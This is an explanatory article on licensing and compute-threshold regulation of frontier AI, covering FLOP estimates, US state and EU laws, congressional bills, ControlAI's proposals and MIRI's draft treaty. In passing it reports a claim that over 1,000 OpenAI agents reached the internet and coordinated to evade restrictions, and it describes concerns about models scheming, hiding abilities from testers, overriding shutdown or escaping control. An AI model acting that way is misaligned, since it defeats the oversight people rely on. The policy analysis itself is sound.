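# Licensing and Compute-Based Oversight of Frontier AI

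## What training compute is and how laws already use it

Licensing of frontier AI is a proposal to require companies to get government permission before they train, keep or release one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Compute-based oversight uses AI chips and the amount of calculation they perform to decide which models deserve attention and to check what their developers are doing. The two ideas usually appear together because a licensing authority has to decide whom to license, and the amount of calculation used to train a model is one of the few relevant facts about it that can be expressed as a number.

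In 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was openly calling for AI licensing, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. That October, President Biden signed an executive order containing a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a legal duty applies. This was the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article. Several legislatures have since enacted their own thresholds, which trigger requirements for reporting, publication and audits, but not licenses.

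### Training a model and running it

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training starts with random parameters and a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. Developers call this main stage pre-training and follow it with others, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

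After training, a model's parameters stay fixed while it responds to users' requests. This is called inference, and the arithmetic it requires is inference compute. One answer takes a minute fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model answers millions of people, so its total inference compute can exceed its training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90 percent of the workload at its cloud division, and puts the hardware needed to run a single copy of a large model at perhaps a few dozen chips. This matters for oversight because a frontier training run has needed thousands of chips working together for weeks, whereas copies of the finished model can run in many places at once.

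### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has traveled. Computing speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). People easily confuse the two. CSIS, for example, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second when discussing legal limits that count total operations.

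For most language models a short formula gives a decent estimate of pre-training compute:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Working backward through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

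Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and well below the 10^26 threshold common in American laws. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. On a cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second (a plausible working rate for Nvidia's H100), the run would take about 52 days. A cluster of that size, which Sastry and colleagues use as an illustration, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

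The developer chooses N and D in advance, so it can tell before training starts whether a planned run will exceed a threshold. But the formula is only an approximation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters in use. The formula also leaves out all compute used after pre-training.

Which computation counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. When *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates usually covered only the final pre-training run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's current statute, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.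 A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on later stages is therefore over California's threshold of 10^26, even though the pre-training run alone is under it.

### Why regulators chose compute

The argument for using compute is that it affects what a model can do and that governments can regulate it. On the first point, researchers have found "scaling laws," regular relationships in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow. Developers have responded by training with more compute. According to figures used by Sastry and colleagues, compute for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and the skill appeared rather abruptly at about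 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a rough guide to how capable a model is likely to be, but not to which specific tasks it will be able to do.

The second part rests on four properties of the hardware. Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill industrial buildings, need special power connections and can cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Whoever holds the chips can also cut off a user's access. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips can be counted, and their speed and memory are known. Finally, very few firms can make them. In the market figures from 2020 to 2023 that the paper uses, Taiwan's TSMC held about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips,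 and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors. The Dutch company ASML built all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print such chips.

Sastry and colleagues also expect rules on how people use finished models, like those governments apply to most products, but they doubt that these would be enough for the worst risks. A thief or a foreign government could copy a model's weights and run them on a modest number of machines that no regulator would notice. Some harms also spread far beyond where the model runs, and they mainly cite the design of a new pathogen as an example. They draw a parallel with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls precursor chemicals as well as the weapons.

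The parallel only holds if dangerous models really do need a great deal of compute, and people in the field disagree about whether they do. Those who proposed thresholds have mostly made modest claims for them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination and spares universities and small companies, which can't afford training runs of that size anyway. On this view, the threshold has to catch most of the models worth examining but doesn't have to measure danger precisely.

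As algorithmic efficiency improves, a fixed compute threshold lets through more capable models each year, even if no one decides to relax the rule. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a model gains from a given amount of training compute, and it rises as researchers find better network designs, training methods and data. A developer whose methods are twice as efficient as they were on some reference date can spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP and get what used to take 10^26. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the reference date. A statute based on raw operations counts only the 5 × 10^25. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months, a pace that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes from earlier research. After three years, an ability that once required 10^26 FLOP would require about 6 × 10^24,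 which is below both the European and American thresholds.

### From notification to prohibition

A threshold determines who is covered, but not what the government may do to them. The proposals differ much more than their shared vocabulary suggests in the powers they would give the government over, for example, a company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Under a notification rule, the company must tell the authorities about a training run, but the notice doesn't give them power to stop it. Many laws also require the company to publish information. An audit rule goes further by having an outside party inspect the company's records and practices and report whether it has complied with the law or its own safety plan. The run can continue during the audit. Under a licensing rule, the company needs an agency's approval before it can train the model (or release it, depending on the scheme).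 The agency can refuse permission or withdraw it later. A prohibition makes the run unlawful whatever precautions the company takes, and the company can't apply for permission.

Stricter rules require more of the state. Almost any office can receive a notice, but licensing requires officials who can judge whether a model is safe enough, and a prohibition requires some way to find people who train in secret. Governments can also choose the compute threshold separately from the rule it triggers. The same threshold of 10^26 operations has been used for federal notification and for audits in Illinois, and a legislature could use it for licensing too.

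### The thresholds in law

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Compute line | What crossing it triggers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notice to the federal government of training, plus results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
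| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Safety duties on developers, including a shutdown capability; customer checks by computing providers | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10^23 for basic duties; 10^25 for the top tier | Basic: documentation and a copyright policy. Top tier: model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
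| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Above 10^26, with extra duties for firms above $500 million in revenue | Published safety information and incident reports | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Published safety information, incident reports and a filed disclosure statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Published safety information and incident reports; yearly outside audits of large firms from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

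The executive order is no longer in force, but CSIS finds that its threshold of 10^26 operations remains the reference point for most state bills. The order's threshold for biology was a thousand times lower, which implies that a specialized model may be worrying even when trained with far less compute. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

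SB 1047 would have applied the same 10^26 figure more strictly. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill's cost test and its separate threshold for fine-tuning. After the veto, the legislature kept the 10^26 figure and passed a lighter bill, SB 53. The law firm Cooley's guide *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that SB 53 then became the model for New York's law. Governor Hochul signed the final New York text on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, with what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state mandate for independent safety audits.

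The European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. Using public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because outsiders can't estimate the compute used to train a model if its developer discloses too little. The EU's AI Office can also place individual models below 10^25 in the top tier.

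Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, Keith reported on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand.

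None of the six measures in the table is a license, because under each of them a developer can begin a training run of any size without official approval. New York's law resembles one in form. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file, renewed every two years, and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and no official has to judge the model safe before the developer can operate it.

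## The case for licensing the development of advanced AI

Supporters of licensing think an official should have to judge a frontier model safe before its developer can go ahead. Under most product regulation, a company can sell something without that approval, and if it hurts people, they sue or a regulator orders a recall. That is tolerable when the damage is limited and the company can get the product back. Supporters argue that the damage from the most capable AI models may not be limited, and that developers may be unable to get the models back.

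*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes an early version of the argument. It says that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting them, that nobody can reliably prevent misuse of the model once it is available, and that it is hard to stop its abilities from spreading. If a released model turned out to help people design a pathogen, fining the developer afterward would not stop an epidemic. If the model were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, deleting the original would leave every copy working. A closed model would pose the same problem if somebody stole it.

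Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, and that it could be too burdensome for the systems of 2023. They recommended it only if models came to pose severe risks to the public. Those who want licenses now believe that models already pose such risks, or will so soon that a law passed later would come too late.

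The other half of the argument is competition. A company that delays a model to test it loses customers to rivals that don't wait. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, September 2026) lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and charges that none had taken meaningful steps to honor them. It also says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The charge about broken promises is sweeping and comes from the bill's sponsors, but the argument doesn't require every promise to fail, because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. A license would make every company in the country wait on the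 same terms. It wouldn't bind companies abroad, which is why many supporters also want a worldwide cap on training.

The people arguing for licensing have changed since 2023. That year, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, supported licensing in Senate testimony, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan framework, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Now the most ambitious proposals come from progressives in Congress and from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes statements of support from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. The Trump administration opposes licensing. Its Executive Order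 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a new model's release, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

### Licensing the company, the training run or the release

A government could require developers to get permission to work on advanced AI at all, to start a particular training run, or to release a finished model. Proposals often combine these requirements, but each can block a different activity.

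Officials grant a company license if the firm is fit to do the work, which requires, for example, good enough security and safety staff who can halt a project. If they withdraw the license, the firm must stop everything it does above the compute threshold. But a well-run firm can still produce a dangerous model, and officials who license only the firm have no occasion to examine that model.

Requiring permission for each training run is the only form of licensing that can prevent a dangerous model from being created, and therefore from being stolen. But the regulator has to decide before there is a model to test, based on the developer's plan, the intended amount of compute and the record of earlier models. If abilities do appear unexpectedly, that evidence will sometimes be misleading.

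When a company asks to release a model, testers can examine the finished model. Refusing permission then keeps it from the public, though for an open-weight model, refusal has little effect after release. Refusal also can't undo an earlier theft or leak, which is one reason *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests development licenses as a complement to deployment licenses. And it does little about how a company uses a model internally, as with the OpenAI agents in Sanders's example, which were running inside the company that built them.

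### Three bills in Congress

Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill went to the Commerce Committee on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and did not advance.

Hawley and Blumenthal followed in September 2025 with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), reproduced in AGORA. The bill tracker LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

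Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23 and 24, 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Both versions are in committee.

| | S. 5616 (Romney, 2024) | S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025) | S. 5493 / H.R. 10538 (Sanders–Casar, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | 10^25 or more |
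| Who can change it | Congress, on advice from the Commerce Department every two years | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Department | The secretary of a new AI department, every year |
| Before training | Safety and security standards, but no approval | Duty to take part in federal testing, but no approval | A pause; afterward, a company charter and a filed plan |
| Before release | Developer's own test and a notice; officials may review and prohibit | Must be taking part in federal testing; no pass mark | Federal approval |
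| Heaviest penalties | 10 years in prison; fines up to $1 million a day | Fines of at least $1 million a day | 20 years in prison; loss of authorization; forfeiture of assets |
| Status, early December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee | In committee |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill creates a license in the full sense. Under S. 5616, by contrast, a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office could veto a release. The developer would have to submit a notice and its test results, and the office could then choose whether to open a review. If it didn't, the developer would need no further permission.

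S. 2938 is weaker than its penalties suggest. A developer that refused to take part in the testing couldn't release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. But a developer that took part could release the model whatever the testers found. The program covers what the bill calls scheming, which includes a system hiding its abilities from the people running it. Even if a model schemed in every test, its developer would receive a formal report and could still sell it. The bill's larger purpose is to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to recommend licensing requirements, ways to monitor AI hardware automatically, and rules that keep up with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The testing program would end after seven years unless renewed.

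Sanders and Casar propose pausing the development of advanced AI, then licensing it. During the pause, The Standard reports, no one could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Firms would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

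This licensing system comes with a permanent ban on superintelligence and on systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how the department interpreted these traits. If it read "deceive" broadly enough, the ban could cover models that people already use.

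The lower threshold also matters in practice. On the CSIS count given earlier, it would cover about eighteen models instead of three.

None of this is close to becoming law. The Associated Press considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass when it appeared, and both pending proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless their sponsors reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on "day 1." *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also worked on an intermediate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models without requiring a license for each one.

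### From application to appeal

A developer would have to apply for a license if it crosses the compute threshold, and it knows before training whether it will. For a training license, ControlAI wants the developer to submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including how it would shut the system down if the danger became unacceptable. Officials reviewing a finished model need much more information. S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand the code, the training data, the weights and details of how the developer built the model.

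The applicant then has to show that the model is safe enough, which requires a definition of "enough." S. 5616 defines it in the most detail. The office would first determine how far a person could get toward creating a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. Developers would then run a test designed by the office to measure how much the model adds to that baseline, and officials would use a standard rubric to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. The baseline matters because a model that only repeats information already in libraries adds little danger, even if the subject is alarming. But the office could not require tests for any other risk, so a model that resisted human control would pass if it did not help with weapons or hacking. S. 2938 does cover loss of control, and under it government red teams would test models by attacking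 them as a skilled, hostile user would.

Under S. 5616, the federal cybersecurity agency would work with the National Security Agency to write security standards that protect a model's weights from theft. Developers would also have to follow federal safety standards while preparing their data and training the model.

A license can impose continuing conditions on a developer in addition to an initial test. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 would have granted licenses only to developers that maintained programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and it would have let the regulator audit applicants. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, would also have a new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to override a shutdown command. A regulator could therefore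 approve a model on condition that its developer first removes a dangerous capability.

Sanders and Casar want the agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage, including training. On the 20,000-chip cluster used as an example earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 145 days, but one of 10^25 takes only about 15, so an inspector who visited every three months would probably miss the shorter run. To monitor runs that short, the agency would need officials on site or reports from the developer at fixed points in the run.

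S. 5616 gives officials 90 days for the first review of a model and five more to announce the result, and they must explain a prohibition. The developer can then ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90. A company that used every step in turn could wait about nine months, and competitors may overtake its product in less time. The bill contains no separate power to withdraw a model that has already passed.

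The Sanders–Casar bill would still regulate models after they are approved. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and companies could lose their authorization to operate.

Under licensing, the burden of proof falls on the developer, who can't proceed until officials are satisfied. Anthropic has proposed nearly the reverse. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that, under the bill Anthropic drafted, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal court in Washington that it posed an imminent risk of causing at least $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. If the evidence is unclear, a model would stay on the market under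 Anthropic's bill but off it under licensing. Much of the case for licensing rests on the view that it is better to keep a safe model off the market by mistake than to leave a dangerous one on it.

### ControlAI's national regulators

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a design that any country could adopt. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes that study advanced models. The proposal would turn these institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of license.

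Developers would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Cloud providers and data centers capable of more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks to establish who is renting the computing power. Companies building on a licensed model would need an application license, with automatic approval if they didn't make the model significantly more capable.

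The threshold for data centers is low. At the working rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, 250 chips would reach it, and a facility that size would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. ControlAI's proposal would therefore require licenses for many operators that couldn't train a covered model by themselves. That makes sense if the concern is that a developer will spread one training run across many small sites, but the regulator would have to supervise far more businesses than there are frontier developers.

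The regulator would also enforce rules that apply to models of any size. Nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligent system, or one that can escape its designated environment. Every system would need a safety case, a robust argument for why it won't use its dangerous capabilities. The rules would also bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which, taken literally, would forbid a developer from letting a model write training code for its successor. A company that broke these rules could lose its licenses, have its systems deleted and face prosecution.

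More recently, ControlAI has focused on outright bans. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

### What the position assumes

Licensing protects the public only from models whose developers must apply for a license. Under the Sanders–Casar bill as introduced, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would need no approval, however capable it was. S. 5616 covers models designed for biology or chemistry only if they too exceed 10^26 operations, whereas Biden's executive order set a lower threshold for biology. ControlAI's prohibitions do apply below the threshold, but someone would first have to discover that a model had a prohibited ability, and small developers would have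 no duty to let a regulator inspect their models. Licensing therefore works only if training compute remains a fair guide to danger, or if the threshold moves as the relationship between the two changes.

Licensing also requires the authorities to notice a developer that doesn't apply. S. 5616 would have required the owners of the largest data centers to report each facility's location and the owner's name. Officials would have known where training could happen, but not whether it was happening. The bill's customer checks covered only foreign buyers and renters, so an American company could have rented chips for an undeclared training run without being checked. S. 2938 leaves hardware monitoring to a future recommendation.

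The officials also have to be good at a job that hardly exists yet. S. 5616 authorized $50 million for its office, which could hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and borrow others from eight named agencies. They would have had 90 days to find out what a model could do, which even its developer might not fully know. The Sanders–Casar bill depends even more on its regulator, because the pause can't end until the department is fully staffed and has written its rules. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty if it disliked AI, or fill them quickly and write weak rules if it disliked the law.

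## The case for an international limit on training

National licensing can't stop a company abroad from carrying out a training run that officials at home have refused to allow. Some supporters of strict control therefore want governments to agree on a worldwide limit on training and to inspect one another to enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals, including a treaty for a global compute cap and a plan from the campaign group PauseAI that would also limit the number of parameters in a model.

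The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They fear that a superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of that would justify a halt, which might have to last decades.

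They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. President Trump puts the American lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By either estimate of the American lead, a pause by one country would give safety research far less time than MIRI thinks it may need.

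### The limits in the draft treaty

Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, and runs below 10^22 would need no permission. Runs in between would fall under a licensing system operated jointly by the United States and China. The developer would have to report the run in advance, let officials examine its code and training data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only techniques on an approved list, and an international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

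The draft treats existing models separately. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so governments can't stop people from running them, but the draft would prohibit further training of any such model beyond 10^23 operations. The technical body could grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

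The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws and lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

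MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but a developer can only measure those after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce superintelligence, or a model that can do AI research by itself, so MIRI prefers to set the limit well below the current frontier, at 10^24 operations. It also expects a year or two to pass before any agreement takes effect, and 10^24 operations will produce a more capable model by then. MIRI admits that its limit is still a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 operations using the methods available when the treaty began.

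This reasoning supports a low limit but not 10^24 specifically. Someone equally unsure could defend 10^23, or accept 10^25 because models of that size have not caused a catastrophe. MIRI's margin may also be too small to cover the delay. Published estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years at the slower rate, a run of 10^24 would match one of 9 × 10^24 today. At the faster rate, it would match one of 3.6 × 10^27. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient.

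### Finding the chips and inspecting them

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. They assume that an H100 can sustain about 10^15 operations per second, which is faster than the rate used earlier because it relies on less precise arithmetic. Sixteen of them would then need this long to reach the upper limit:

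10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Larger clusters would get there much sooner, so the draft's timetable starts with them.

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to perform 10^24 operations | How easily authorities could find it | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
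| 100 | 4 months | With difficulty below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | With difficulty | Year 2 |

The treaty text is stricter than this timetable, since it gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely.

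The 1,000-chip cluster is the most troubling case in the table. It might escape notice, yet it could complete a forbidden run in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and 1 percent of the lower figure would be enough to build one. MIRI concedes that authorities probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips.

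New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Officials would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy the chips or the equipment to make them. The United States and China could also cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile chips and then quit the treaty.

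Inspectors at the declared sites would check what the chips were doing, using cameras, power readings and other methods. A country that suspected a hidden site in another country could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to open the site. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

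The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and, eventually, on what the draft calls protective actions. These start with sanctions and similar measures and extend to cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centers. A country could act on credible evidence without the council's approval, and the council would review the action afterward. Such threats might deter a small country, but they would be very dangerous between two nuclear powers.

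### Why limit training instead of use

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would find it much harder to restrict only what people do with trained models than to limit training itself. Peter Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, so his paper extends MIRI's argument and is not an independent check on it.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Authorities trying to stop the training therefore need to find a large industrial site, but stopping the use would require them to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

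Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either, because a government that deleted every copy it knew of would still have no way to prove to a rival that none remained. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training, because they spread the model across many chips and save intermediate versions.

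Barnett would therefore stop training before it produces a "catastrophically dangerous" model. His definition includes a model that could substantially help build a more dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. A model that does AI research well enough would thus count even if it couldn't harm anyone directly.

The contrast between training and use is weaker for models that become more capable when they run for longer. A limit on training wouldn't prevent extra inference compute from making an otherwise acceptable model dangerous. Barnett notes that this much inference might still require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

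### How governments could lose the option

Barnett mainly asks whether governments that don't want a halt today could still impose one later. He identifies fifteen developments that could prevent this, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each one would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Authorities can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Operators learn to defeat chip monitoring |
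| Training limits lose their effect | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need far less compute | Developers can train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; a model that can spread by itself gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement lack credibility |

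The five "almost impossible" entries mostly involve information. Once researchers know how to train a model cheaply, or a dangerous model's weights have spread, governments can't take back the knowledge or the files. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

Hardware is somewhat different because governments can, in principle, find and move physical chips. Most AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centers. Even if that remained true, smaller operators could accumulate enough untracked chips for a dangerous training run, because the number of chips they hold matters more than their share of the total.

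Barnett rates a refusal to accept inspection as reversible because leaders can change their minds. But his analysis also suggests that reversing a refusal could become harder with time. If chips are scattered or training needs fewer of them, inspectors must enter more places, and governments have more reason to keep them out.

Barnett recommends acting early because there is no clear warning before any of these options disappears. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from cloud providers instead of owning hardware. He also recommends research on chip monitoring, mandatory reports from developers on what their models can do, and more diplomacy with China. These measures would cost much less than a halt, and a government could support them without accepting MIRI's view of superintelligence. But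 his ratings are judgments, and if the point of no return can't be identified, nobody can show that it is close.

### Would governments accept it?

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They think leaders who understood the danger would act, and they suggest reaching an agreement in stages. The two countries would first issue joint declarations, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Other countries would have a reason to join because members could keep buying and using AI chips. That incentive should work on countries that import their chips, but it gives little leverage over the United States and China, which would have to agree first.

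Either of those governments might also sign and then run a secret program. Military data centers are an obvious place to hide one, and the draft would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, which other members might consider unfair. Scher and colleagues rely partly on people to expose cheating. They estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to frontier work, so others might notice if many of them disappeared into a hidden project. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. Barnett points out that controls on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

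An international limit on training would sacrifice large benefits if future models turned out to be safe. People could keep using today's models, and developers could keep building specialized systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease. But new general-purpose models would have to use less compute than some that are already available, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider the alternative much worse. The arrangement also depends on existing models being safe enough to leave running. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were, but warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, if abilities kept advancing before a treaty took effect.

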